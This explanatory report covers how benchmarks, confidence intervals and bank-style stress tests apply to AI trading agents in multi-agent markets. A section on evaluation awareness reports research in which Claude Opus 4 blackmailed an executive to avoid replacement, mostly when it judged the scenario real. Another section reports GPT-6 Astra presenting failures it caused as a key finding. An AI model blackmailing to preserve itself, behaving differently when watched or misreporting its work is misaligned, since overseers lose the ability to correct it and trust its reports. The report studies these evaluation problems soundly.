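# Stress-testing and uncertainty quantification for AI models in realistic multi-agent settings

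## What are benchmarks, stress tests, multi-agent settings and systemic risk?

Developers and buyers of artificial intelligence (AI) usually compare systems with benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with scoring rules. Benchmarks leave out much of what a system encounters in use, including its users, changing conditions and other automated systems. Stress tests and uncertainty quantification address this gap. A stress test examines how a system behaves under severe but plausible conditions, while uncertainty quantification estimates the probability that an output, action or test result is wrong. Banks and their supervisors have run stress tests since 2009, and many financial firms may come to rely on similar AI models.

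### A trading agent with a score of 95%

Suppose a bank uses an AI agent to recommend trades in shares and bonds. The agent is built around a model, a program that has learned its behaviour from data instead of following rules written by a programmer. The agent consists of this model plus the tools and instructions that let it pursue a task over several steps. It reads the news, looks up prices, works out a position, and then sends a recommendation to a trader or places the order itself. The Bank of England's *Financial Stability in Focus* (2025) similarly describes agentic AI as systems that take autonomous action towards a goal, use tools and learn from feedback. In April 2025 the Bank of England did not yet see autonomous AI trading models in widespread use, though it thought their future use plausible.

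Before adopting the agent, the bank checks a benchmark and finds that the underlying model scores 95% on a set of finance questions. Real models have reached similar scores. *Reasoning Models Ace the CFA Exams* (Patel, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tested a group of models on 980 mock questions for the Chartered Financial Analyst qualification. Google's Gemini 3.0 Pro scored 97.6% on the first of the three exam levels, and OpenAI's GPT-5 scored 94.3% on the second. The metric, or rule that turns performance into a number, was accuracy for the multiple-choice questions, meaning the share answered correctly. Another AI model graded the written answers at the third level against a marking guide.

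A score of 95% is good evidence that the model can answer similar questions, which supply the facts and have one correct option out of three. In deployment, when the bank uses the agent in its daily work, traders leave out details, prices change while the agent is working, and nobody has an answer key. Distribution shift is the general term for a difference between the cases in a test and the cases in use. It can appear without any change in the model, for instance when interest rates start to rise after years of falling.

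Other banks now adopt similar agents. When one agent makes a large sale, it moves the price at which all the others trade, and their reactions move it again. In an exam, by contrast, a candidate's answer to one question doesn't change the next. A multi-agent setting is an environment in which several agents act and each one's actions change what the others face.

Similar agents may make the same mistakes. If the agents of five banks each err independently in 5% of cases, all five will be wrong together in about one case in three million. If they share a model and all its errors, all five will be wrong in one case in twenty. Real models probably fall somewhere in between. *RealFin* (2026), a comparison of models on accounting and investment exams, reports that all five general-purpose models in it scored 81.82% on economics questions, which would match nine right answers out of eleven. The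 models may still have missed different questions, and a tie is not very surprising with so few questions.

Correct answers can also cause trouble. Advice to sell a bond may be sound for one bank but cause ruinous losses if ten banks follow it in the same minute, because their sales push down the price. The Bank of England warns that AI-based trading could lead firms to take increasingly correlated positions and act alike under stress, which would amplify a shock. This could happen even if every firm managed its own risks well. The 95% score doesn't measure this risk, because the benchmark tested only one model at a time.

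### Kinds of uncertainty

Better information would eliminate some of the agent's errors but not others. Statisticians call uncertainty that more information can reduce epistemic, and uncertainty that it can't reduce aleatoric. *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (Hüllermeier and Waegeman, 2019) illustrates the difference by asking whether a coin will land heads or tails, and whether the Swahili word *kichwa* means head or tail. A person who speaks no Swahili may be equally unsure about both, but can look up only the second answer (it means head).

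The trading agent's uncertainty about tomorrow's reaction to an unexpected announcement is mostly aleatoric, while its uncertainty about the repayment terms of a bond whose contract it has not read is epistemic. A bank can reduce epistemic uncertainty by fetching the contract, adding training data or passing the case to a specialist, but it can respond to aleatoric uncertainty only by taking a smaller position or holding more money in reserve.

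One common way to measure the two is to compare several models that all fit the available data. The total uncertainty of their combined forecast is then the sum of two terms:

total uncertainty = average uncertainty within each model + disagreement between the models

The first term is aleatoric uncertainty and the second is epistemic uncertainty. Both are measured in bits. A certain outcome has zero bits of uncertainty and a fifty-fifty outcome has one. If ten models all give a share a 50% chance of rising, the total uncertainty is one bit, and all of it is aleatoric because the forecasts are the same. If five models put the chance at 100% and five put it at 0%, the combined forecast is still 50% and the total is still one bit. But all of it is now epistemic, because each model's own forecast has zero uncertainty and the whole bit comes from the difference between forecasts.

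Specialists do not agree on these definitions. Kirchhof, Kasneci and Kasneci (2025), in *Position*, note that in a split like the one just described, epistemic uncertainty is at its maximum if defined as disagreement, but close to zero if defined by the number of explanations still possible, since only two remain. They also cite experiments in which estimates of the two quantities rose and fell almost together, with rank correlations between 0.8 and 0.999, so the methods were hardly measuring separate things. Conversation makes the distinction even less clear, because uncertainty about an ambiguous request looks irreducible until the agent asks a follow-up question. *Extending Epistemic Uncertainty Beyond Parameters Would Assist in Designing Reliable LLMs* (2025) similarly notes that the coin's fall becomes more predictable to anyone who knows its exact physical state. *The Origins of Stochasticity*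 (2026) calls the split too crude for language models, though useful as a foundation. That seems fair. The distinction is more useful for asking whether more information would have prevented an error than for reporting two separate measurements.

It also matters what the uncertainty is about, which may be a single answer, such as whether a particular bond is overpriced. A trader asking this wants a calibrated confidence figure, meaning that 80% of the answers given 80% confidence are right. Hüllermeier and Waegeman give the example of a patient, who cares much more about how reliable a test result is in her own case than about how reliable the test is on average.

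A benchmark score is also uncertain because a different set of questions would have produced a different score. Patel and colleagues found that GPT-5 scored 94.3% on the second exam level and Gemini 3.0 Pro scored 93.2%. That is a difference of two questions out of 176, and GPT-5's results had a standard deviation of 2.9 percentage points.

The behaviour of a whole system is the hardest to predict. There is no answer key for whether the agents of ten banks would together turn a fall in prices into a crash, and crashes are too rare to average over. Well-calibrated answers and a precise benchmark score do not settle the question, because they describe only one model. Bank supervisors had a similar problem before the 2008 financial crisis, when figures for individual banks gave them little warning.

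### How bank stress tests work

A bank's capital is the part of its funding that belongs to shareholders, and it absorbs losses before depositors and other lenders lose anything. A supervisory stress test estimates how much capital the bank would have left after a bad period. In *Learning from other Domains to Advance AI Evaluation and Testing*, the law professor Kathryn Judge describes the usual steps. The regulator writes a severe scenario, the bank supplies data on its business, and the regulator's models project how the bank would fare. If too little capital would remain, the regulator usually makes the bank build up more by holding back dividends and share repurchases.

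The Federal Reserve (2026), the US central bank, applied such a scenario to 32 large banks in June 2026. In the scenario, unemployment rises by 5.5 percentage points to 10%, and prices fall by 30% for houses, 39% for commercial property and 58% for shares. The banks' projected losses total nearly $708 billion. The main measure of a bank's strength is its common equity tier 1 ratio, which is its highest-quality capital as a share of its assets, with riskier assets weighted more heavily.

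| Common equity tier 1 ratio, 32 banks together | Per cent |
|---|---|
| Actual, end of 2025 | 12.8 |
| Lowest point in the scenario | 11.2 |
| End of the scenario, early 2028 | 12.7 |
| Required minimum | 4.5 |

The ratio falls by only 1.6 points despite the large losses, in part because the banks go on earning interest throughout the projection.

These figures estimate what would be left if the scenario happened, but not how likely the scenario is, so much depends on which scenario is chosen. Til Schuermann, writing for the Systemic Risk Centre (2026), cites the 2023 US test as a warning. Its single scenario assumed a recession with falling interest rates, at a time when central banks were raising rates steeply to fight inflation. Schuermann recommends using at least three scenarios, as well as reverse stress tests, which start from a given loss and search for plausible ways a bank could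 suffer it.

Bank stress tests spread because older safeguards had failed. Before the crisis of 2007–09, supervisors relied on two ratios, one of capital to total assets and one of capital to risk-weighted assets, and neither indicated trouble in 2007. American regulators ran the first supervisory tests in early 2009, during the crisis. Judge stresses that these tests were credible because Congress had already given the Treasury $700 billion, which it could use to recapitalise any bank that was found short of capital and could not raise it from investors. Regulators could therefore risk finding weak banks. They published detailed results for each bank, which helped to restore trust, and supervisors kept the method after the emergency. At the end of 2006, American banks held $486 billion of common equity against $10.1 trillion of assets, or about 5%; by the end of 2024, they held $2.1 trillion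 against $23.6 trillion, or about 9%. Schuermann credits stress testing with the largest role in that increase.

### From one bank to the whole system

A stress test that projects each bank's losses separately misses the losses that banks cause one another. In the lecture *Systemic Risk in Finance*, Grzegorz Hałaj, a stress-test specialist at the European Central Bank, divides the spread of these losses into rounds. In the first, depositors withdraw money and banks sell assets to pay them. In the second, those sales depress prices, other banks that hold the same assets suffer losses, and conditions worsen for everyone. Many tests assume that a bank's holdings stay fixed for the whole scenario. This makes banks easy to compare, but it rules out the sales that spread losses between banks.

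Adding up the results for individual banks is still useful. Nathanael Benjamin of the Bank of England has described how British tests informed both the capital buffers of individual firms and a buffer that applies to the whole sector. But the total leaves out interactions between banks. Demekas (2015), in *Designing Effective Macroprudential Stress Tests*, argues that a test of the system has to include how institutions respond to a shock and to each other, and assess the resilience of the system as a whole.

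Making a stress test's scenario harsher does not make up for leaving out the ways markets amplify a shock. Aikman (2026), in *Are stress tests still worth the stress?*, calculates that the Bank of England's 2021 scenario assumed a fall in world output about seven standard deviations below the average. The real shock of 2020 was broadly similar in size, but in 2020 markets also stopped working properly as investors rushing for cash sold assets at fire-sale prices. Research from Rebuilding Macroeconomics, a British network of economists, finds that tests without such amplification may underestimate the buffers that banks need. The Bank of England has since run system-wide exercises that include firms other than banks.

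In AI research, "stress test" usually has the narrower meaning of probing one model with hard or hostile inputs. *RealFin* does this with exam questions revised to leave things unsaid, as real users do. The change that makes an input hostile can be very small. Hüllermeier and Waegeman reproduce an example in which a program correctly labelled a scathing film review as negative, but labelled it positive after researchers changed one "this" to "that". When the subject of the test is a bank, a market or a group of interacting agents, "stress test" means a severe scenario instead.

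### Systemic risk and the flash crash of 2010

A test of the system is meant to detect systemic risk, the risk that losses or failures spread until the financial system can no longer do its normal work. *Systemic risk*, from the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), uses a definition worked out with the International Monetary Fund (IMF), which requires that an impairment of the financial system disrupts financial services and that the disruption could seriously harm the wider economy. One bank's loss on a risky investment does not meet this definition. The European Union's AI Act instead uses "systemic risk" for large-scale harm from the most advanced AI models.

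The flash crash of 6 May 2010 shows how automated traders can produce such a disruption together. The official account is *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010), by the staff of two American market regulators, the CFTC and SEC, which *The Flash Crash*, by Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, quotes at length. At 2:32 p.m. in New York, on a day of nervous trading, a mutual fund group started a program to sell 75,000 futures contracts on the S&P 500 share index, worth about $4.1 billion. Its target was to sell 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, whatever the price. With too few other buyers, high-frequency traders, whose computers trade within fractions of a second, began to resell the contracts to each other. Each resale added to the volume, so the program sold more. The price fell by more than 5% in four and a half minutes, according to the report extract in Mother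 Jones (2010). The exchange's automatic safeguard then halted trading for five seconds, and the futures price steadied. The disruption had already reached other markets, where more than 20,000 trades went through at prices that differed by at least 60% from those a few minutes earlier. By 3:08 p.m. most prices had recovered.

The crash ended too soon to do the lasting economic harm described in the second part of the definition, and the selling program was a simple rule with no AI in it. The crash is still a useful case because of how the market participants interacted. In his statement *Crash Cart*, Bart Chilton (2010), a commissioner at one of the regulators, concluded that there was no single culprit. Kirilenko and colleagues later examined the transactions account by account and found that the high-frequency traders kept to the same trading pattern during the crash as on the three days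 before it. These traders and the other short-term intermediaries together never held more than 6,000 contracts net, while the fund wanted to sell 75,000.

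## Why do benchmark scores often fail to predict performance in use?

A bank that picks a trading agent because its model scored 95% on a finance exam assumes that the score indicates how well the agent will trade. Construct validity is the degree to which a test score reflects what the test is meant to measure. Psychologists developed the idea for traits that cannot be observed directly, such as personality, and AI researchers have borrowed it for abilities such as reasoning.

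### From a phenomenon to a claim

*Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns et al., 2025) describes a benchmark as a chain of four parts. The phenomenon is the ability of interest, the task is what the model has to do, the metric scores its answers, and the claim is what people conclude from the score. In GSM8K, a widely used set of school mathematics problems, the phenomenon is multi-step mathematical reasoning. The task is to give short answers to word problems, the metric is the share of answers that match the key exactly, and the usual claim is that a high-scoring model reasons well. The bank makes the further claim that a model with a good grasp of finance will trade well.

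To assess how sound such chains are, Bean and colleagues collected 46,114 articles from six leading conferences on machine learning and language processing. A keyword search cut these to 2,189, and screening with OpenAI's GPT-4o mini model cut them to 522. Twenty-nine expert reviewers then kept 445, each of which introduced a benchmark for large language models, the text-predicting programs behind chatbots and most agents.

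The problem often starts with how a benchmark defines the phenomenon it is meant to measure. Of the articles, 78.2% defined their phenomenon, but 47.8% of those definitions were contested, meaning that the phenomenon has many possible definitions or no clear one. For example, two benchmarks can both claim to measure "harmlessness" but reward different behaviour. The review also found that 61.2% of the articles treated their phenomenon as a combination of several abilities, and a low overall score on such a benchmark doesn't show which ability is missing.

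Benchmark tasks may differ greatly from the work a model does in use. Fewer than 10% of the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks, such as writing a correct database query from a plain-English request. More than a quarter used only artificial tasks, such as answering questions about what the characters in a made-up conversation believe.

A benchmark's questions are also a sample of all those its makers could have asked, and many makers used whatever was at hand, which is called convenience sampling. It was the only sampling method in 12.3% of the benchmarks, and 27.0% used it as part of their strategy. Bean and colleagues give the example of a mathematics contest that forbids calculators. Its problems use numbers that are easy to work with by hand, so a model's score on them would not predict how well it handles larger numbers.

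Most of the benchmarks (81.3%) relied at least partly on exact matching, which works better for scoring arithmetic than for scoring an investment memo. Only 16.0% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. About half of the articles (53.4%) presented evidence that their benchmark measured what it was meant to measure, and 31.2% compared the benchmark with a more realistic setting.

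These figures depend on reviewers' judgement, and the reviewers agreed only moderately. When a second reviewer coded 46 of the articles, agreement averaged 0.524 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The review also leaves out benchmarks that companies release without peer review, and it stops at 2024. Developers have since built more benchmarks from professional work. Epoch AI's *What do economic value benchmarks tell us* describes how bankers, consultants and lawyers wrote the tasks for one of them, APEX-Agents, and how language models then helped to make the tasks harder. It is unclear whether the harder tasks still resemble ordinary work.

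To learn how far a particular score departs from performance in use, researchers have to change one condition of the test and see how the score changes, because a count of design flaws doesn't measure that gap.

### Questions the model has already seen

Language models learn from huge collections of text, much of it from the web, and these collections can include published benchmark questions, a problem called contamination. A model may then reproduce an answer that it could not have worked out. Bean and colleagues point out that this can happen even when developers act in good faith. Contamination also has a slower form, in which developers keep whichever training methods raise the score on a popular benchmark, until the methods fit that benchmark especially well. Models scored significantly lower on new problems that researchers wrote to resemble those in GSM8K, probably because of contamination.

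Mercor, a company that supplies AI developers with training data and tests, makes a similar comparison for GDPval, OpenAI's benchmark of professional tasks from 44 occupations. It reports each model's scores on the original public tasks and on an extended version with tasks from Mercor.

| Model | Public version (%) | Extended version (%) | Drop (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 78.6 | 65.3 | 13.3 |
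| Claude Opus 5 | 85.6 | 62.9 | 22.7 |
| Grok 4.6 | 86.0 | 61.8 | 24.2 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 84.5 | 58.9 | 25.6 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 85.2 | 57.8 | 27.4 |

The drop alone proves little, because the added tasks may be harder. The change in ranking is more interesting, since Claude Fable 5 comes last of the five models on the public version and first on the extended one. The other models may have trained on the public tasks or similar ones, or Mercor's tasks may require different skills. Mercor also sells this kind of material, so it benefits if public tasks no longer seem useful. Mercor's *APEX Benchmarks* reports smaller drops for newer models, with Google's Gemini 4 Argon losing 9.5 points and Claude Opus 5.5 losing 12.5.

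Test designers can also write tasks where memory is misleading. In *LLMs are not stochastic parrots*, Zimmerman, Beauregard and colleagues (2026) described invented languages to five models and chose rules so unusual that familiar word patterns would often lead to wrong answers. The models' output shifted in the direction the rules required, and some translations matched the answer key exactly. This is good evidence that models can do more than repeat common patterns. The researchers needed a special design to get this evidence because recall and reasoning can produce the same answer on ordinary questions.

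### Changes in wording and software

Distribution shift can also lower scores on questions the model has never seen. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (Kearns, 2025) cites several experiments in which paraphrasing a question, or changing the names in an arithmetic problem, drastically shifted models' scores.

An agent's performance also depends on the software around the model, which determines what data it can see and which tools it can use. ShellBench, a benchmark of everyday personal tasks built from emails, calendars, receipts and phishing messages, tests the same models in several of these software environments. *AI agents failed more than a third of everyday task attempts*, a UA.News summary of a TechCrunch article, reports that Meta's Muse Wonder Full scored 56% in an environment called Pi and 38.1% in Anthropic's Claude Code. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra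 beat Claude Fable 5.2 in Pi but lost to it in Claude Code.

The choice of model generally had a stronger effect than the environment. But a bank that connects an agent to its own systems creates an environment that no leaderboard covers, and the model that ranks higher on a leaderboard may perform worse there.

### Averages and rare, costly errors

Accuracy gives every question the same weight. Suppose two trading agents each handle 95 of 100 orders correctly. The first makes five mistakes that cost £1,000 each. The second makes four such mistakes and a fifth that costs £10 million. Both score 95%, but the first loses the bank £5,000 and the second £10,004,000. If the expensive mistake happens once in several thousand orders, a benchmark with a few hundred questions will probably miss it.

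ShellBench counts some serious errors separately. Agents broke at least one safety requirement in 15.7% of all attempts, and in about 10% of the attempts that produced a generally correct result. In one task, agents recommended duplicate or incorrect bill payments in 40.3% of cases. The researchers also ran every task three times under identical conditions. GPT-6 Astra, the highest-scoring model, succeeded in all three runs on fewer than half of the tasks. A user who gets a good result once may therefore get a bad one when repeating the same task.

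Partial credit can also hide failures. AA-Briefcase, a benchmark of long office tasks, gives a model thousands of untidy files and grades the finished work against a list of criteria. In June 2026, Artificial Analysis (2026) reported that Claude Fable 5 had the highest pass rate on these criteria but met all of them on only 3% of tasks. If a task has 20 criteria, even a model with an independent 90% chance of meeting each one would meet all 20 only about 12% of the time (0.9^20).

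### Scores and what users need

A model can also score well on a metric and still produce work that its user wouldn't accept. The Remote Labor Index tries to address this by using real freelance projects, including architecture, animation and data analysis. According to Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*, human evaluators compare an agent's work with a paid professional's, and the agent gets credit only if its version is at least as good. The best agent now meets that standard on 15.8% of projects, up from 2.5% when the index came out. Leading models score above 80% on the public GDPval tasks, which also come from paid work, so a score on "real work" is hard to interpret without knowing which tasks were tested and whose standard was applied.

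Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, tried the same approach on its own staff's jobs. *The Epoch Brief* (Mantell and Stewart, 2026) describes a first round in October 2026 with six models and 11 tasks, from designing graphics to drafting short research articles. Graders used the criteria they would apply to an employee. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) found that the two leading models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the criteria on average. Every piece of their work would have needed revision or been unacceptable from a human colleague.

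One of the errors would have been hard to catch from the write-up alone. GPT-6 Astra had to run a small experiment on other models, and it set their limit on text length so low that 22% of the runs could not return an answer. It then presented these failures as a key finding about the models' abilities.

Models with similar benchmark scores can perform differently at real work. Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra roughly tie on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into a single number. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, reports results of 17 November in which Fable 5.2 averaged 82% on Epoch's own tasks, graded by hand, and GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65%. None of the six models in the study met the employee standard on any task, although two Claude models reached a contractor's level at analysing a data centre. On research tasks, the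 models reused existing ideas, relied on first attempts and had trouble identifying the main findings. They also preferred their own output to better work by people, so benchmarks that use one model to grade another should be treated with caution.

Epoch is a single employer with a small set of tasks, and its staff both chose the tasks and set the standard for judging them. A gap of 17 points there may shrink or reverse elsewhere. It reverses in OpenAI's own results for Agents' Last Exam, a test of multi-step professional assignments. GPT-6.2 Astra finished 5.5 points ahead of Fable 5.2 on that test, according to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026). The scores are not quite comparable, because Astra's covers 122 tasks and Fable's covers 113. A buyer comparing the two models can therefore find evidence that either one is better, or that they are tied.

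Users' impressions of GPT-6.2 Astra are similarly mixed. *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, by the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, quotes Every, a company with a team of 30, as saying that nobody there who tried the model on their daily work went back to it. Other users, especially those with hard mathematical problems, were delighted. These reactions can't replace measurement, but they fit a model that is strong at what many benchmarks reward.

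### People who use the model differently from the test

Users leave out details that a benchmark question would supply, and they may also misread or ignore the answer. Bean, Payne and colleagues at Oxford measured the effect in a randomised trial, *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (2026). They gave 1,298 people in Britain medical scenarios written by doctors. Each participant had to name conditions that might explain the symptoms and choose a course of action, such as staying at home or calling an ambulance.

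The language models named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases when the researchers gave them the full descriptions directly. Participants who consulted the same models named one in fewer than 34.5% of cases, which was no better than a control group whose members used whatever sources they liked. The models alone identified the right course of action in 56.3% of cases on average, and the people using them did so in fewer than 44.2%.

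The transcripts show failures on both sides. Some participants gave too little information, and others received a correct suggestion among several but did not take it up. The team also tried replacing the participants with language models that acted as patients, an inexpensive way to make a test more realistic, but the simulations did not predict the failures of real people either. The models in the trial, including GPT-4o, are now old. Newer ones may be better at asking for missing details, but only another trial with people could show whether that has closed the gap.

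With the trading agent, the trader takes the patient's place, and the bank's profits depend on what its traders ask the agent and which of its recommendations they follow.

### Models that behave differently when they seem to be tested

Some models also detect signs that they are being tested, which researchers call evaluation awareness. In *Agentic Misalignment*, Lynch, Wright and colleagues (2025) placed Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 in a fictional company where it could blackmail an executive to avoid being replaced. They instructed it to consider first whether the situation was real. It blackmailed the executive in 55.1% of the runs in which it treated the situation as real in its written reasoning, and in 6.5% of those in which it treated the situation as a test.

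The researchers did not assign these beliefs at random, so something else about a run may have influenced both the belief and the behaviour. Even so, the difference is large enough that a reassuring average could come mostly from runs in which the model recognised the test.

Models seem to be getting more aware of when they are being tested. OpenAI's safety report on GPT-6.2 Astra, which thezvi quotes in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, notes more signs of this evaluation awareness than in GPT-6 Astra. Evaluation awareness probably has little effect on finance exams, because a model has few reasons to answer a question about bond yields differently in a test. Tests of conduct are more vulnerable. A bank testing whether its agent will respect a trading limit would have to make the trial look like an ordinary working day, and a capable model may still notice small differences.

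### How far does a general ability carry over?

Despite these problems, models that do well on one benchmark tend to do well on others. If a general ability produces this pattern, even an imperfect benchmark gives some evidence of how well a model will trade, just as school marks give some evidence of how well a person will do in a job.

Psychologists study such patterns with latent factor models, which explain many observed scores by a few abilities that nobody observes directly. In the simplest version,

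score on a benchmark = weight × underlying ability + measurement error

where the weight expresses how strongly the benchmark depends on the ability. Kearns fitted models of this kind to results from the OpenLLM Leaderboard, a large public collection of scores. One dominant factor emerged, as it often does in human intelligence tests. But it appeared to be a stand-in for size, meaning the number of adjustable values inside each model. Larger language models do better at almost everything, so their scores rise together, much as shoe size and vocabulary rise together in children because both increase with age. A correlation of this kind is little help to a buyer who is choosing between two models of similar size.

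Kearns then added model size to the explanation. In the resulting "structured capabilities model", size influences several abilities, which produce the scores, with some measurement error. The dominant factor disappeared. The remaining abilities predicted scores on benchmarks outside the fitted data more accurately than an existing method based on scaling laws, the formulas that relate a model's performance to its size. So something more specific than size carries over from one test to another. But Kearns checked this only against other benchmarks, which share many of the features that distinguish a test from actual use.

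The leading models also have different strengths that a single score does not show. In *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, Lee reports that GPT-6 Astra led Claude Fable 5.1 by 166 to 164 on Epoch's index but trailed it by 164 to 167 on software engineering alone.

Evidence from actual work suggests that progress on benchmarks partly carries over. One sign is the rise in the Remote Labor Index. Epoch also removed a basic chart-making task from its study because Fable 5.1 usually produces an acceptable chart on the first try, and Epoch's staff now partly automate that step.

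Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that benchmarks lead forecasters to expect too much of AI. These forecasts extrapolate the length of task an AI system can complete, measured by the time a person would need. Naam compares them with data on how staff at OpenAI and Google use AI, and concludes that the length of task OpenAI's agents could complete with 80% success grew far more slowly between June and October than the forecasts implied. One likely reason is that benchmark makers favour tasks with clear-cut answers, which are easy to grade. The comparison leaves out most of Anthropic's work because the company has not published equally detailed data.

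### What a benchmark can support

Bean and colleagues consider GSM8K a generally valid measure of performance on grade-school mathematics questions, though contamination has probably inflated scores over time. They are more doubtful about using it to support claims about logical reasoning in general. By the same standard, the bank's exam would justify the claim that the model can answer exam questions about finance.

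That modest claim is still useful for checking minimum function. A model that can't work out a bond's yield from the figures in front of it is unlikely to trade bonds well, so a low score is a good reason to reject it. The bank should first check that the format didn't cause the failure, since 21.1% of the benchmarks in the review required structured output that can be difficult in itself. A high score is weaker evidence because the agent also needs many things that the exam doesn't test.

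Benchmarks are also useful for detecting change. If the bank keeps the questions, software and settings fixed, a sudden fall in the score after an update is a sign that something has gone wrong, even if nobody knows exactly what the score means for trading.

Both uses depend on a sound benchmark, which buyers can't assume they have. When Epoch reviewed eight benchmarks in October 2026, it verified one, judged three flawed and found too little information to assess the other four. A bank could therefore check the benchmark's questions and answer key first, then set a pass mark that an agent must reach before the bank pays for a trial with its own traders, data and software.

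## How uncertain is a test score?

A bank that sets a pass mark for its trading agent needs to know how much of a score depends on which questions happened to be on the test. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) treats the questions as a random sample from a much larger, imaginary pool, so the score is an estimate of how the model would do on the whole pool. NIST, the US standards agency, calls performance on the whole pool generalized accuracy and performance on only the test's questions benchmark accuracy (*New Report*, 2026). The bank is interested in generalized accuracy because it will never need those exact questions answered again.

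### The standard error

Suppose the model gets 180 of 200 questions right, a score of 90%. Count each right answer as 1 and each wrong answer as 0. If the model's true success rate is p, one result has a variance of p(1 − p), and the average of n independent results has a variance of p(1 − p)/n. The square root of that is the standard error, the typical distance between a score and the true rate:

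standard error = √(p(1 − p)/n) = √(0.9 × 0.1/200) ≈ 0.021

The observed 90% serves as an estimate of p, the unknown true rate. By the central limit theorem, the average of many independent results roughly follows the bell-shaped normal curve, and 95% of the area under that curve lies within 1.96 standard errors of its centre. That gives a margin of about 4 points and a 95% confidence interval from 86% to 94%. The 95% means that if the bank repeated the test many times with new questions and calculated an interval each time, about 95% of those intervals would contain the true rate.

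If the bank's pass mark is 88%, this test can't show whether the model really meets it. Halving the margin of error would require four times as many questions, or 800. Bean and colleagues found that most benchmark makers don't report a margin of error.

### The dispute over small tests

The formula is unreliable when a test is short or a score is close to 0% or 100%. If a model gets 20 out of 20, the estimated standard error is zero, as if the model could never fail. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals With Fewer Than a Few Hundred Datapoints*, simulated thousands of tests with known success rates and counted how often the formula's intervals contained the true rate. With 100 questions, intervals that should have contained it 95% of the time did so 92.5% of the time. The bootstrap, which estimates the margin by repeatedly redrawing questions from the test,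 also did badly.

They recommend two replacements, the Wilson interval and a Bayesian interval. The Wilson interval contains every success rate p that would make the observed score unsurprising, meaning that the score lies within 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n) of p. It uses the variance at each candidate rate, so it doesn't shrink to a single point when the score is perfect. The Bayesian method starts by treating all success rates as equally likely and updates on the results. For 20 right out of 20, its interval runs from about 84% to just under 100%.

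*Agent Money Benchmark* (Chen, Hsieh and Fu, 2026) tests whether agents spend a client's money properly. Three models each passed 79 of 80 payment tasks. The normal formula would put their true pass rate between 96% and an impossible 101%, while the Wilson interval runs from 93% to 100%.

Miller recommends the normal formula for tests with many questions. Bowyer and colleagues agree that it works with thousands, but they argue that nobody can say in advance how many are enough and that the alternatives are just as easy to compute. Their simulation gave the Bayesian method some advantage, because it drew the true rates from the same even spread that the method assumes. But Arawjo (2026), in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, tested many methods on fewer than 100 items, partly with real benchmark results. Arawjo also chose Wilson for right-or-wrong scores and advised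 against the bootstrap. For the bank's 200 questions the choice hardly matters, since the Wilson interval runs from 85% to 93%.

### What makes the margin wider

All these intervals assume that the questions are independent. Financial exams often ask several questions about one company report, and a model that misreads the report may get all of them wrong. The variance then grows by a factor that survey statisticians call the design effect:

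design effect = 1 + (m − 1)ρ

Here m is the number of questions per report and ρ is the correlation between results on the same report. If the 200 questions come from 40 reports with five questions each and ρ is 0.5, the variance triples and the margin grows from 4 to 7 points. Miller found that allowing for such groups roughly tripled the standard error on one reading test, DROP, but raised it by only 10% on another, RACE-H.

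Qiu (2026), in *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, tested one small model on sets of 100 mathematics problems. The scores had a standard deviation of 2.7 points when every problem came from a different template and 9.2 points when ten templates supplied ten problems each. The usual confidence intervals were equally wide in both cases, so with ten templates they contained the true score only about half the time. Correcting for groups after the test works poorly when there are few groups, so Qiu proposes estimating ρ beforehand from a pilot or from earlier models' results.

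The model adds randomness of its own, because it can answer the same question differently each time. The total variance has two parts:

variance of the score = (variance between questions + average variance within a question)/n

Asking each question K times divides the second part of the variance by K but leaves the first unchanged. In Miller's example, where the chance of a correct answer is spread evenly from 0 to 1 across questions, four answers per question halve the total variance, and no number of repeats can remove more than two-thirds of it. An analyst who treats five answers to each of 200 questions as 1,000 independent results will therefore report a margin of error that is too small. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, criticises another common shortcut, reporting only how much the score varies between runs, because it leaves out the uncertainty from the choice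 of questions.

### When an AI model does the grading

An AI grader's mistakes can bias a test score as well as make it less certain. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) describes a grader by its sensitivity, the share of right answers it accepts, and its specificity, the share of wrong answers it rejects. Suppose these are 95% and 80%. A model that is right 90% of the time will then score 0.95 × 90% + 0.20 × 10% = 87.5%. Correcting the score means solving this equation for the model's true accuracy, which divides the margin of error by 0.95 + 0.80 − 1 = 0.75. On 200 questions, the margin rises to about 6 points, and it rises further if the bank has estimated the grader's error rates from a small sample.

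Different graders also make different mistakes. In *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, Messing (2026) had three AI graders assess 141 responses from a safety benchmark. Differences between the graders' average verdicts made up 43.8% of the variance in the overall result. Across Messing's safety and political applications, ordinary standard errors were 53% to 70% too small. Adding questions does not reduce the error that comes from the grader, as *Ask Which, Not How Good* (2026) also shows, because the same grader scores every new question. In Messing's projections, using three graders and three versions of the prompt would cut the standard error by 49%, at nine times the cost.

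Another remedy is to have people grade a random part of the answers. Prediction-powered inference, which Arawjo adapts to nine common statistical tests, takes the AI grader's average over all answers and adds the average difference between the human and AI grades (human minus AI) in the part that people checked. Arawjo's simulations suggest that researchers shouldn't skip this step when the AI and human grades agree closely, though they often do. On five-point rating scales, the risk of finding a difference that didn't exist was highest at agreement levels of 0.80 to 0.90, which researchers usually call "almost perfect".

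### Comparing two models on the same questions

A bank choosing between two models cares about the difference between their scores. If both answer the same questions, the hard ones tend to lower both scores together, and this shared part cancels out:

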